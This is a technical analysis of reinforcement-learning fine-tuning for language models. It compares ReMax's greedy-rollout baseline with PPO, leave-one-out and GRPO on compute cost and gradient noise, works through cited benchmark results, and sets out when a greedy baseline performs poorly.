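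The formula also assumes that PPO trains once on each batch of rollouts. If PPO makes $E$ passes over the same rollouts, it takes $t_{\text{gen}} + 2E\,t_{\text{back}}$, and ReMax is faster when $t_{\text{gen}}$ is less than $(2E-1)\,t_{\text{back}}$. PPO made four passes in the GPT-2 experiment, where ReMax reached a comparable reward 2.2 times as fast. The extra passes let PPO learn more from each rollout, which helps more when rollouts are slow to generate.

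### A chat reply and a reasoning trace

Li and colleagues justify dropping the value model partly by arguing that rollouts take little time in RLHF. They say that generating a response and computing its reward takes at most 10 seconds for models of up to 7B parameters. Reasoning models produce much longer outputs. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that one rollout step typically takes 15 to 20 minutes with a 32B reasoning model, and that rollouts can take 70% of the compute when outputs can be up to 16,000 tokens long.

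During generation, the GPU has to read the model's weights and the stored results for all earlier tokens from memory to produce each new token, so memory bandwidth limits the speed. During training, the whole text is already available, so the GPU can process all its tokens in parallel.

The table applies the formula to both cases. The chat column uses Li and colleagues' PPO timings on four GPUs with offloading. The reasoning column is a hypothetical example in which a 15-minute rollout step takes up 70% of PPO's iteration time.

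| | Short chat reply | Long reasoning trace |
|---|---|---|
| One generation | 4.7 s | 15 min |
| One backward pass | 12.3 s | 3.2 min |
| PPO iteration | 29.3 s | 21.4 min |
| ReMax iteration | 21.7 s | 33.2 min |
| ReMax time ÷ PPO time | 0.74 | 1.55 |

For the chat reply, ReMax removes a 12.3-second backward pass and adds a 4.7-second generation. For the reasoning trace, it removes a 3.2-minute backward pass and adds a 15-minute generation. If generation's 70% share of training time refers to training without a value model, one backward pass on the reasoning trace takes 6.4 minutes. The ratio of ReMax's time to PPO's then falls to 1.31, so ReMax is still slower.

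Other reports give generation an even larger share of training time. *ReFlow* (2026) cites around 80%, and adds that generation takes even longer for agents that work over many turns. At $f = 0.8$, ReMax takes 1.7 times as long as PPO.

Li and colleagues tested a faster variant, ReMax-fast, which stops the greedy rollout at 128 tokens, half the usual length. It doesn't shorten the sampled rollout, and the gradient stays unbiased. ReMax-fast earned a reward comparable to the full method's, but stopping at 64 tokens made the results much worse. On four GPUs with offloading, an epoch took 1.6 hours, which is 1.8 times as fast as PPO. The paper's figure of 2.1 times again compares a run without offloading (1.4 hours) with PPO with offloading (2.9 hours).

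Li and colleagues expected that halving the length of the greedy rollout would cut its generation time by three quarters, because attention computation grows with the square of the length. They measured a saving of about half. On four GPUs without offloading, total generation time fell from 9.2 to 6.8 seconds, a saving of 2.4 of the 4.6 seconds spent on the greedy rollout.

With half-length greedy rollouts, the break-even point moves to $t_{\text{gen}} = 2\,t_{\text{back}}$, still far below the ratio in the reasoning example, where $t_{\text{gen}}$ is 15 minutes and $t_{\text{back}}$ is 3.2. Truncation is also unsuitable for most reasoning tasks. A reward model can score half an answer, but a verifiable reward depends on the final result, which a trace cut off halfway usually lacks. Such a trace gets 0, so the baseline would be 0 for most prompts and the method would become plain REINFORCE.

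### ReMax in training libraries

HybridFlow is the system behind verl, an open-source library for training language models with reinforcement learning. Sheng and colleagues turn PPO into ReMax in HybridFlow's programming interface by adding one call to the policy's generation function, with sampling switched off, and deleting the value model code.

The HybridFlow paper also benchmarked ReMax, using Llama models of 7B to 70B parameters on up to 128 A100 GPUs. Each batch had 1,024 prompts, and every prompt and response was 1,024 tokens long. For 7B models on 128 GPUs, HybridFlow processed 1.53 times as many tokens per second as OpenRLHF, the best competing system, when both ran ReMax, and 1.68 times as many when both ran PPO. Each figure compares two systems running the same algorithm, so neither shows whether ReMax is faster than PPO.

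In the same paper's measurements of HybridFlow, policy generation and training together took 58.9% of an RLHF iteration. The value, reward and reference models took the other 41.1%, so removing the value model cannot save more than that, and the greedy rollout uses up part of the saving. The greedy rollout does not add to the time spent moving the policy's weights between their training and generation layouts, because both rollouts use the same weights. In an earlier system, that transfer took up to 36.4% of an iteration for a 70B policy with training and generation on different GPUs.

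### Value models on separate GPUs

The break-even formula assumes that the policy and the value model share GPUs and train in turn. If the value model has its own GPUs, both can train at the same time, and PPO's iteration takes only $t_{\text{gen}} + t_{\text{back}}$. ReMax, using only the policy's GPUs, then takes $t_{\text{gen}}$ longer per iteration, however short the outputs are.

But ReMax also uses fewer GPUs. The GPUs that hold PPO's value model could instead generate ReMax's greedy rollouts while the others generate the sampled ones. This would reduce ReMax's iteration time to about $t_{\text{gen}} + t_{\text{back}}$, roughly the same as PPO's on the same hardware.

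With equal-sized models, Sheng and colleagues found that sharing GPUs between the models was best on clusters of 16 to 64 GPUs. On larger clusters, it was often better to give each model its own GPUs, because adding more GPUs to a model brought diminishing gains. For 13B models on 128 GPUs, the best arrangement gave 64 to the policy, 32 to the value model and 16 each to the reward and reference models. With a 13B policy and 70B value and reward models, the value model took 64 of the 128. ReMax has no value model, so it saves the most hardware when the models have separate GPUs, but its time saving is also least certain in those set-ups.

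### Asynchronous rollouts

Many recent systems generate rollouts and train at the same time. In a synchronous system, training waits for the slowest rollout in the batch while most GPUs sit idle. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes a system that uses separate groups of GPUs for the two stages and trains on whichever rollouts have finished. *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that separating the stages also lets each one use the settings that suit it.

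DeepSeek switches the same GPUs between generating rollouts and training. Once enough rollouts have finished, training interrupts the ones still in progress. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), nearly all of the company's reinforcement learning now runs asynchronously.

With asynchronous training, the greedy rollout need not slow down updates, but it still requires extra compute. If PPO needs 70 GPUs for generation and 30 for training to keep both stages busy, ReMax needs about 140 for generation and 15 for training to make the same number of updates per hour, because it generates twice as many rollouts and trains one model instead of two. ReMax therefore uses 1.55 times as many GPUs as PPO, the same ratio as for minutes in the reasoning example.

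Slow rollouts are also more likely to delay ReMax, because it needs both of a prompt's rollouts to compute the advantage. If one rollout in ten is slow, and the two are independent, 19% of prompts have at least one slow rollout.

Asynchronous systems also train on rollouts from slightly outdated versions of the policy. This is a problem for the sampled rollout, because its gradient assumes that it came from the current policy. *DORA* (2026) limits how many versions old a rollout may be and corrects for the difference with a ratio of probabilities. An outdated greedy rollout doesn't cause this problem, as Kool and colleagues showed for routing problems with a frozen baseline policy.

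### The discarded rollout

ReMax uses the greedy rollout only for its reward, because a rollout whose advantage is always zero gives no gradient. Half of the generated text therefore supplies just one baseline reward per prompt.

Methods with a leave-one-out or group-mean baseline train on every rollout they generate. Like ReMax, they don't need a value model, so they have the same memory advantage over PPO. *Reinforcement Learning Optimization for Large-Scale Learning* (2025), which describes Alibaba's ROLL library, notes that several current algorithms leave the value model inactive.

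With two sampled rollouts per prompt, such a method takes $2\,t_{\text{gen}} + 2\,t_{\text{back}}$ per iteration, one more backward pass than ReMax. In the chat example, it takes 34.0 seconds against 21.7 for ReMax, or 57% more time for twice as many training rollouts. In the reasoning example, it takes 36.4 minutes against 33.2, only 10% more. The percentage of time ReMax saves by training on only one of its two rollouts shrinks as outputs get longer.

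## Does one greedy rollout do better than the average of several samples?

One greedy rollout probably does no better than the average of several samples if both methods generate the same number of rollouts per prompt. Training with a leave-one-out baseline learns from every rollout, while training with a greedy baseline uses one of them only as a reference. In captioning, averaging does slightly but consistently better. For language models, few published comparisons include a greedy baseline, and most of those give the two methods different numbers of rollouts.

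### Luo's captioning experiments

Luo made the first direct test in captioning, comparing SCST with a variant of it. Both start from the same kind of cross-entropy model and train on five sampled captions per picture. SCST also decodes a sixth caption greedily and uses its score as the baseline. In Luo's variant, each caption's baseline is the mean score of the other four, a leave-one-out method that Mnih and Rezende proposed in 2016. The variant runs slightly faster because it generates one caption fewer.

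The table gives CIDEr scores for captions generated with beam search on the MSCOCO test images. UpDown is an attention model, and "long" means a larger batch and more training.

| Model | Greedy baseline | Leave-one-out baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FC | 104.5 | 105.3 | +0.8 |
| Att2in | 117.4 | 119.5 | +2.1 |
| UpDown | 122.7 | 123.9 | +1.2 |
| Transformer | 126.6 | 129.6 | +3.0 |
| UpDown, long | 127.2 | 127.9 | +0.7 |
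| UpDown, long, mean of 5 seeds | 127.3 | 127.9 | +0.6 |

The five-seed result is the most reliable. For each seed, Luo pretrained one model with cross-entropy, then continued training it separately with each method. Leave-one-out scored higher than SCST in all five pairs, by 0.2 to 0.8 points, and its worst run (127.7) beat SCST's best (127.6). A paired t-test gives a p-value of about 0.005. The gain is real but small, about the same size as SCST's lead over a learned baseline on Att2all. On the seven other metrics, the averages differ by at most 0.2.

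Luo concludes that longer training and larger batches cannot close the gap, though they did shrink it on UpDown from 1.2 points to 0.7. We would expect the gap to shrink if the greedy baseline's only disadvantage were noise, since more data averages noise away. Luo also measured the gradient variance after each epoch and found it lower with leave-one-out throughout training.

In another run, Luo replaced the greedy caption with one extra sampled caption as the baseline. CIDEr on UpDown fell from 122.7 to 122.1, so greedy decoding beat a single sample but lost to the mean of four. Luo attributes the drop to one sample being a very noisy estimate of the expected reward, whereas the greedy score may be biased but is more stable. Each method was run only once, so this 0.6-point difference is weaker evidence than the five-seed result.

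The ordering fits the σ/√n threshold from the variance calculation. If gradient noise alone determined the scores, the greedy score would be between half and one standard deviation from the mean score of sampled captions.

Later captioning work, including MedPAIR-SCST and the experiments with GRPO, also moved towards averaging several samples, but the gain can be small. In Gao and colleagues' word-by-word method, five sampled completions beat one greedy completion by only 0.3 points.

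### The same number of rollouts per prompt

Luo's comparison gave SCST a slight advantage, because SCST generated six captions per picture and leave-one-out generated five. If both methods instead generate $N$ rollouts per prompt, the model trains on $N-1$ of them with the greedy baseline and on all $N$ with leave-one-out.

Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the sampled rewards and $\delta$ the gap between the greedy reward and the mean reward. In the simple model from the variance calculation, the noise from one trained rollout is proportional to $\sigma^2 + \delta^2$ with the greedy baseline and $\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{N-1}\right)$ with leave-one-out. Averaging over the trained rollouts gives

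$$\text{greedy: } \frac{\sigma^2 + \delta^2}{N-1}, \qquad \text{leave-one-out: } \frac{1}{N}\cdot\frac{N\sigma^2}{N-1} = \frac{\sigma^2}{N-1}$$

The leave-one-out gradient is therefore less noisy unless $\delta$ is zero, in which case the two methods tie. (The leave-one-out terms share rewards, so they are not independent, but this changes the result only by an amount comparable to the squared length of the true gradient, which is usually tiny next to the noise.)

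The earlier threshold compares baselines for a single trained rollout and doesn't account for training on the other samples too. It therefore seems to contradict this result, because it allows a greedy baseline to beat the mean of $n$ samples.

The tie at $\delta = 0$ follows from the identity between leave-one-out and group-mean advantages, which *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) also gives. The $N$ differences from the group mean sum to zero, so only $N-1$ of them are independent. The greedy method also makes $N-1$ comparisons, all with the same reference.

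The table uses the earlier captioning example, with a mean of 0.6, a greedy score of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.4.

| Rollouts per prompt | Trained, greedy baseline | Noise | Trained, leave-one-out | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.250 | 2 | 0.160 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.083 | 4 | 0.053 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.036 | 8 | 0.023 |

The greedy baseline is 1.56 times as noisy as leave-one-out in every row because two effects offset each other as the number of rollouts grows. Going from two rollouts to eight, the share of training data lost to the greedy baseline falls from a half to an eighth, while the leave-one-out reference improves from one noisy sample to an average of seven.

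For a policy with only two possible outputs, the greedy baseline and leave-one-out can be compared exactly at $N = 2$. Let $p$ be the probability of the more likely output and $\Delta$ the difference between the two rewards. The greedy method updates the policy only when it samples the less likely output, which has probability $1-p$, and it changes each softmax score by $p\Delta$. Leave-one-out updates the policy whenever the two samples differ, which has probability $2p(1-p)$, and it changes each score by $\Delta/2$. At $p = 0.9$, the greedy method makes an update of 0.9Δ in 10% of cases, and leave-one-out makes one of 0.5Δ in 18% of cases. Both average 0.09Δ, but the expected squared update is $2p$ times as large with the greedy baseline. Since $p$ is at least one half, leave-one-out is never noisier here.

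For the same number of rollouts, the greedy method takes less time because it needs one fewer backward pass per prompt. For the short chat replies timed earlier, ReMax can process 1.57 times as many prompts in the same time as a method that trains on two rollouts per prompt. This reduces its noise in the example from 0.25 to 0.16, the same as leave-one-out. For the long reasoning trace, the factor is only 1.10, and ReMax's noise falls only to 0.23.

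The simple model also leaves out cases like the earlier one, where longer outputs earned higher rewards and the greedy reward was closer than the mean to the optimal baseline.

### Comparisons on language models

*Back to Basics* brought the leave-one-out baseline to RLHF, but it does not settle whether that baseline does better than a greedy rollout. Ahmadian and colleagues chose leave-one-out because it makes full use of every sample. They cite ReMax as concurrent work that also generates extra samples to reduce variance, but do not list it among the methods they compare against. Those methods are PPO, plain REINFORCE, DPO and RAFT, which fine-tunes the policy on the best-scoring of several samples.

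Three later papers report scores for both baselines.

In *REINFORCE++*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama-3-8B model on 20,000 chat prompts, using a reward model fitted to about 700,000 human preference pairs. ReMax generated two rollouts per prompt and trained on one. Leave-one-out and GRPO each generated four and trained on all of them.

*Optimizing Case-Based Reasoning System for Functional Test Script Generation* (2025) describes a system at Huawei that writes software tests by adapting three similar past tests. The model has about 7 billion parameters, and the reward measures how well the functions in the model's script match those in the correct script. ReMax again had two rollouts and the other two methods had four. Each score comes from a single run.

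Huang, Sheng and Zheng (2025), in *Variance-Aware Baselines and Adaptive Learning Rates for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on maths problems with verifiable rewards. They capped every run at 285 training steps, but the number of rollouts could still differ between methods. Their results table gives one score per method, with no measure of variation across seeds.

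| Test | ReMax | Leave-one-out | GRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat-Arena-Hard (Hu and colleagues) | 45.1 | 44.6 | 46.8 | – |
| Test scripts, dataset 1 | 68.80 | 69.88 | 70.80 | – |
| Test scripts, dataset 2 | 59.10 | 60.97 | 62.17 | – |
| AMC23 (Huang and colleagues) | 45.00 | 47.50 | 52.50 | 52.50 |
| GSM8K (Huang and colleagues) | 82.41 | 83.93 | 85.60 | 81.05 |
| MATH-500 (Huang and colleagues) | 70.80 | 70.60 | 70.20 | 69.40 |
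| OlympiadBench (Huang and colleagues) | 24.55 | 23.81 | 23.07 | 24.11 |

Leave-one-out beats ReMax in four rows and loses in three, but several of the gaps are too small to mean much. The AMC23 scores are all multiples of 2.5, as they would be on a 40-question test, so the gap there is one question, as it is on MATH-500. ReMax's largest lead in any row is 0.74 points, so these experiments do not show a big advantage for the greedy baseline over leave-one-out.

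The table cannot isolate the effect of the baseline, as the GRPO column shows. GRPO's group mean is equivalent to leave-one-out up to a constant factor, yet the gap between their scores is as large as the gap between leave-one-out and ReMax, and larger in the chat row (2.2 points against 0.5). The first gap must come from other parts of the algorithm, such as GRPO's division of each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With four rollouts and rewards of 0 or 1, this division gives a correct answer an advantage of 1.73 if it is the only one in its group and 1 if the group is evenly split.

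Hu and colleagues prove that this division biases the advantage, and they warn that the advantage can become very large when all rewards in a small group are nearly equal. Plain leave-one-out avoids both problems because it does not divide the advantage.

ReMax's best result is in the chat row, where it scored slightly higher than leave-one-out with half as many rollouts and shorter replies (805 tokens on average against 866). But REINFORCE++ scored 46.7 with a single rollout per prompt. It uses the batch mean as the baseline for every prompt and also divides by the batch's standard deviation. A baseline that ignores the prompt should be worse than the other two, so this score suggests that baseline quality did not limit scores on this task. Hu and colleagues call REINFORCE++ and GRPO statistically tied, but they report neither error bars nor the number of seeds for this comparison.

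The test-script results are the worst for ReMax. Before reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model scored 68.64 and 59.06 on the two datasets, and ReMax improved it by only 0.16 and 0.04. Plain REINFORCE, with one rollout and no baseline, reached 70.11 and 61.92, also beating leave-one-out. *Optimizing Case-Based Reasoning System for Functional Test Script Generation* argues that the retrieved examples leave the model little freedom, so its samples vary little and need no variance reduction. That would explain why a baseline is unnecessary, but not why a greedy baseline would undo almost all of the gain. One possible reason is that samples from such a policy often match the greedy output or score the same, and so contribute nothing to the update.

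Ahmadian and colleagues make a similar argument about fine-tuned language models in general. These models concentrate their probability on a few tokens at each step, so they expect gradient variance to be less of a problem than in other kinds of reinforcement learning. To test this, they varied a PPO setting that trades variance against bias. The reward was highest with the least bias and the most variance, and it fell steadily as they accepted more bias to reduce variance. This shows that lower variance is not worth added bias, but variance could still be harmful, and neither the greedy baseline nor leave-one-out adds bias.

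Huang and colleagues also measured gradient noise as the variance of the gradient from a single rollout divided by the squared length of the true gradient. This ratio was 16,300 for ReMax, 16,700 for leave-one-out, 14,300 for GRPO and 17,400 for PPO. The 2% difference between ReMax and leave-one-out is probably too small to matter. The ratio also measures noise per trained rollout, and when both methods generate the same number of rollouts, leave-one-out trains on one more per prompt. At these ratios, a batch would need about 16,000 rollouts, each from a different prompt, for the noise to be as small as the true gradient.

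Averaging also leaves more room for improvement than a single greedy rollout. Huang and colleagues weighted each reward in a leave-one-out mean by the squared length of its rollout's gradient, which approximates the variance-minimising baseline. This weighting lowered the noise measure to 13,400, 20% below ordinary leave-one-out, and scored higher than PPO, ReMax, leave-one-out and GRPO on all four tests.

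The best-controlled comparison on a language model comes from *Shrinking the Variance* (2025), which reports averages over five seeds. It trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, for 500 steps of 64 questions each, with two, four or eight rollouts per question. Leave-one-out and GRPO did best with eight rollouts, where the average reward for a question is accurate. ReMax performed modestly at all three settings, which the paper attributes to greedy decoding. If its greedy rollouts were not counted in these totals, ReMax used more rollouts than the other methods. A shrinkage baseline, which combines the average for one question with the average for the others in the batch, scored highest at every setting. The model is small and the test is a single dataset, so the result may not carry over to larger models.

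Some newer benchmarks leave out the greedy baseline. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) compares PPO, REINFORCE++, leave-one-out, GRPO and three GRPO variants on maths problems, but not ReMax. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model, leave-one-out averaged 34.75% over eight tests and REINFORCE++ averaged 34.22%.

### More samples or more prompts?

With a fixed number of rollouts, researchers must also choose how many to sample per prompt. Choi and colleagues prove that if baseline quality stays the same, spreading the rollouts over as many prompts as possible gives the lowest gradient variance. They tested this on a 7B model by comparing one rollout per prompt with eight rollouts per prompt on an eighth as many prompts. Both set-ups used the same baselines, computed from separate rollouts, so only the number of prompts differed. Eight rollouts per prompt always gave higher variance, and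 the gap was larger when the prompts came from several domains.

With leave-one-out, more rollouts per prompt also improve the baseline, so the two effects compete. Let $w$ be the noise from one rollout when its baseline is the exact mean, and $v$ the variance of the true gradient from prompt to prompt. With $B$ rollouts in total and $N$ per prompt, the simple model gives a batch noise of

$$\frac{N}{B}\left(\frac{w}{N-1} + v\right)$$

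A greedy baseline multiplies $w$ by $1 + \delta^2/\sigma^2$. Suppose $B$ is 1,024, $w$ is 3 and $v$ is 1. Leave-one-out then has a noise of 0.0078 with two rollouts per prompt and 0.0112 with eight. A greedy baseline with two rollouts per prompt, and the gap from the captioning example, has a noise of 0.0111, which is about the same as leave-one-out with eight rollouts but higher than leave-one-out with two. Leave-one-out is less noisy with eight rollouts per prompt than with two only if $w$ is more than seven times $v$.

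This may be why leave-one-out performs well with few samples. In their main experiment, Choi and colleagues gave all methods the same compute budget and trained on 92,000 prompts from six domains. Leave-one-out with two rollouts per prompt averaged 56.42 over 17 benchmarks on Qwen3-4B and 48.32 on a 7B OLMo model. DAPO, a GRPO variant, averaged 56.75 and 47.96 with eight rollouts per prompt.

Their own method, POISE, also uses two rollouts per prompt, but its baseline is a prediction of the expected reward instead of the other rollout's reward. A small linear model computes this prediction from the policy's internal states. The change raised the averages to 58.10 and 49.92. The better baseline therefore added about 1.6 points, and POISE still trained on both rollouts. The experiment did not include a greedy baseline, which would have left only one of the two rollouts for training.

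## In which situations is a single greedy rollout a poor baseline?

The greedy reward is a poor baseline when it is far from the mean reward of sampled outputs, because the square of that gap adds to the gradient noise. The gap can be large when rewards are 0 or 1, when greedy outputs get stuck in loops, and when training samples at a high temperature. Long outputs and random environments cause further problems. The results for rewards of 0 and 1 follow from arithmetic. Experiments show that greedy and sampled outputs can differ widely in quality, but few of those experiments involved training a policy with a greedy baseline. The arguments about long outputs and random environments rest mostly on reasoning rather than experiments.

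### Rewards of 0 and 1

A verifiable reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The advantage is then 0 when the sampled and greedy outputs are both right or both wrong, and 1 or −1 otherwise. If the policy's samples are correct with probability $p$, a sample has a non-zero advantage with probability $1-p$ when the greedy answer is right and $p$ when it is wrong. Since a non-zero advantage squares to 1, this probability is also the expected squared advantage, which measures the noise in the simple model.

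If rewards are 0 or 1 and a sampled answer is correct with probability $p$, the greedy reward's squared error as an estimate of the expected reward is $(1-p)^2$ when the greedy answer is right and $p^2$ when it is wrong. The mean reward of $n$ independent samples has an expected squared error of $p(1-p)/n$. By this measure, the greedy reward is as good a baseline as the mean of $p/(1-p)$ samples when the greedy answer is right, and of $(1-p)/p$ samples when it is wrong.

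| Success rate of samples | Non-zero advantages, greedy right | Greedy reward equals the mean of | Non-zero advantages, greedy wrong | Greedy reward equals the mean of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 0.11 samples | 10% | 9 samples |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0.43 samples | 30% | 2.3 samples |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1 sample | 50% | 1 sample |
| 0.9 | 10% | 9 samples | 90% | 0.11 samples |

When the success rate is 0.9 and the greedy answer is correct, only one sample in ten changes the policy, but the noise is 0.10, close to the 0.09 from using the exact mean reward as the baseline. When the success rate is 0.3 and the greedy answer is correct, the greedy reward is a worse baseline than a single sampled reward. It is also worse than no baseline, because the noise is 0.7 with it and 0.3 without it. When the greedy answer is wrong, the baseline is 0 and the method reduces to plain REINFORCE.

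The greedy reward is as accurate a baseline as the mean reward of nine samples only if the greedy answer is right on every prompt with a success rate of 0.9. If it is wrong on 2% of these prompts, the average squared gap between the greedy reward and the success rate rises from 0.01 to 0.026, which is about as accurate as the mean of 3.5 samples.

When the greedy answer is correct, a correct sample has an advantage of 0 and a wrong one has an advantage of −1. Training therefore raises the probability of correct answers only indirectly, by lowering the probability of wrong ones, and some of the freed probability goes to other wrong answers. Suppose the correct answer has probability 0.6 and two wrong answers have 0.2 each. Sampling the first wrong answer lowers its softmax score by 0.8, raises the correct answer's score by 0.6, and raises the second wrong answer's score by 0.2. Averaged over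 all samples, both wrong answers' scores still fall by 0.12, because the gradient is unbiased.

Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, tested one-sided training in the opposite direction, with only upward updates. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on a fixed set of its own answers to maths problems. Reinforcing only the correct answers raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 29.8% to 39.8%, and penalising the wrong ones as well raised it to 50.2%. This is only indirect evidence about greedy baselines, because removing the penalties from the loss changes the expected gradient, whereas using a greedy baseline does not. A batch trained with a greedy baseline also contains upward updates, from prompts that the greedy rollout got wrong.

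Prompts with a success rate of 0 or 1 give no gradient with any of these methods. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) points out that in GRPO, too, every advantage is zero when all the rewards in a group are equal. Akgül and colleagues avoided such prompts by sampling 20 answers to each of 150 problems and keeping 50 problems that had both right and wrong answers. But when the success rate is near one half, the greedy reward is only about as good a baseline as the reward of one sampled answer.

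Another remedy is to skip rollouts with zero advantage and generate more until the batch is full. DAPO does this for whole groups, and *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, recommends it when the share of groups with equal rewards keeps rising. With a greedy baseline and no KL penalty, these rollouts contribute nothing to the gradient, so skipping them makes the average gradient larger without changing its expected direction. Neither remedy improves the baseline itself. A better baseline requires an average of several samples or a learned prediction.

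### Greedy outputs that loop

Reasoning models write a long trace before they answer, and greedy decoding can get stuck repeating the same text. Qwen's *Quickstart* recommends a temperature of 0.6 for Qwen3's thinking mode and warns that greedy decoding can cause "performance degradation and endless repetitions". *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports that model providers usually recommend temperatures between 0.6 and 1 to avoid such loops.

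In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured looping on AIME, a US high-school maths contest. They counted a response as looping if any 30-gram appeared at least 20 times. Two of the model families were trained on the outputs of a larger teacher model.

| Model | Looping responses at low temperature |
|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs | 76% |
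| Qwen-32B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs | 37% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| QwQ-32B, OpenThinker3's teacher | 4% |

Pipis and colleagues attribute the loops to imperfect learning. Suppose the training traces move forward 70% of the time and go back to an earlier point 30% of the time, but the model has not learned which of five steps forward is right. It then gives each forward step a probability of 14% and going back 30%. Greedy decoding goes back every time it reaches this point, while a sampled rollout has a 70% chance of moving forward at each attempt. The researchers reproduced this kind of loop in small models trained on a graph puzzle.

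A greedy rollout that gets stuck in a loop typically runs to the length limit without giving an answer, so a verifiable reward scores it 0. The prompt then has no effective baseline, even though the rollout used the maximum number of tokens. A loop adds more noise on easier problems. On a hard problem the mean reward is close to 0 anyway, so a baseline of 0 does little harm. But if samples solve a problem nine times in ten, a loop raises the expected squared advantage to 0.9, from 0.1 when the greedy answer is correct. For OpenThinker3-1.5B, loops were less common on easier problems. Greedy decoding looped in 13% of responses to the easiest AIME problems and 51% of responses to the hardest.

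*Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared greedy decoding with sampling at a temperature of 0.6 on Qwen3-32B compressed to two bits per weight. Greedy decoding was 60.6% accurate and sampling 65.0%. Greedy responses hit the length limit 26.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for sampling, and were 40% longer on average (10,248 tokens compared with 7,325). A greedy baseline would then take noticeably more compute than a second sampled rollout. Such heavy compression damages a model, so these figures probably overstate the problem at full precision.

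Reinforcement learning may not remove looping. Pipis and colleagues found about as much looping in a version of Phi-4-reasoning trained with some reinforcement learning as in Phi-4-reasoning itself.

Greedy decoding is not always worse. Ordinary chat models in the Qwen2.5 and Phi-4 families barely looped in the same study. *EVALOOOP* (2025) ran 13 language models on a coding benchmark that counts how many rounds of writing and summarising code a model can sustain, and they averaged 6.38 rounds with greedy decoding and 6.37 with sampling. In *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025) sampled 1,024 answers per question from Qwen3-4B at each of 12 temperatures, and the model's average accuracy hardly changed with temperature.

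A greedy baseline has to be close to the expected reward on each prompt, so matching the average sampled accuracy is not enough. Suppose half the prompts have a success rate of 0.9 and half 0.1, so sampled accuracy is 50%. Greedy decoding also scores 50% whether it solves exactly the easy half or a random half of the prompts. The average squared gap between the greedy reward and the prompt's success rate is 0.01 in the first case and 0.41 in the second, which is more than four times the variance of the sampled reward on each prompt (0.09).

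A program can detect a loop early, stop the greedy rollout to save the remaining tokens, and use the reward of an extra sampled rollout as the baseline for that prompt. The gradient stays unbiased because neither the loop nor the extra rollout depends on the sampled output used for training. Cutting the greedy rollout short and still using it as the baseline is riskier. Li and colleagues got much worse results when they stopped it at 64 tokens, which is direct evidence that an atypical reference output can harm training.

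### Sampling at a high temperature

Sampling temperature controls how far sampled outputs stray from the greedy one. Training often samples at temperature 1, which leaves the policy's probabilities unchanged. Choi and colleagues did this and set top-p to 1, so no tokens were excluded from sampling. Users often run the same models at lower temperatures, so the gap between greedy and sampled outputs can be larger in training than in ordinary use.

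Suppose an answer depends on 20 choices, each with a probability of 0.9 for the right token and 0.1 for a wrong one, and a single wrong choice makes the answer wrong. Greedy decoding is always right. Samples at temperature 1 are right with probability $0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$, so the expected squared advantage is 0.88 with the greedy baseline and 0.12 without a baseline. At temperature 0.6, the right token's probability rises to 0.975 and the samples' success rate to 0.60. The expected squared advantage is then 0.40 with the greedy baseline and 0.60 without a baseline.

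*The Communication Bottleneck* (2026) measured a large gap between greedy and sampled accuracy when Phi-4 turns a nested expression into another form and back. Phi-4 was right 35.7% of the time with greedy decoding, 30.7% at temperature 0.4 and 13.9% at temperature 1. The drop was steepest for deeply nested expressions, from 34.6% to 12.7%.

These averages are enough to rule out a greedy baseline for this model and task at temperature 1. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a greedy baseline, the expected squared advantage is the share of cases in which the sampled and greedy answers earn different rewards. Greedy accuracy is 21.8 points higher than sampled accuracy, so that share is at least 21.8%. Without a baseline, the expected squared advantage is the sampled accuracy, 13.9%. In the simple model, a greedy baseline is therefore worse than none whenever greedy accuracy is more than twice sampled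 accuracy. This is a calculation from measured accuracies, since the experiment did not train Phi-4 with either method.

The gap can also have the opposite sign. In *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025), models trained with reinforcement learning often did better on maths problems at higher temperatures, while models trained to reduce their own entropy did worse. The size and sign of the gap therefore depend on the training method, and both can change during training. Rennie and colleagues saw a related change in captioning, where the greedy baseline was noisiest in the first epoch.

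Sampling at a lower temperature narrows the gap between sampled and greedy outputs, but it also reduces exploration. The greedy output stays the same, since dividing all the scores by a temperature doesn't change which is highest. The loss must use the log-probabilities at the sampling temperature, or the gradient is biased.

Another remedy, used in one video captioning method, is to multiply the greedy reward by the ratio of average sampled reward to average greedy reward. For Phi-4 at temperature 1, this ratio is 0.39. Suppose samples are right 30% of the time when the greedy answer is right and 5% of the time when it is wrong, which fits the measured averages. The expected squared advantage is then 0.28 with the greedy baseline, 0.14 with no baseline and 0.11 with the scaled baseline. Scaling corrects the average gap but not the error on prompts where the greedy answer is unusually good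 or bad compared with the samples.

### Long outputs

Like SCST, ReMax gives every token of a response the same advantage, apart from the KL penalty. Lambert notes that this is true of algorithms without a value model in general, including those with a leave-one-out baseline. A greedy rollout does not fix this. After the first token where the greedy and sampled rollouts differ, they are separate attempts at the problem, and the difference in their rewards does not show which later steps were good or bad.

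Few of the tokens in a long trace may matter. Akgül and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on maths problems changed a model's most probable token at only 1% to 4% of positions. When they gave the original model the trained model's choices at those positions, its accuracy matched the trained model's exactly. By that measure, a trace of 10,000 tokens has 100 to 400 that matter, and the rest mostly add noise.

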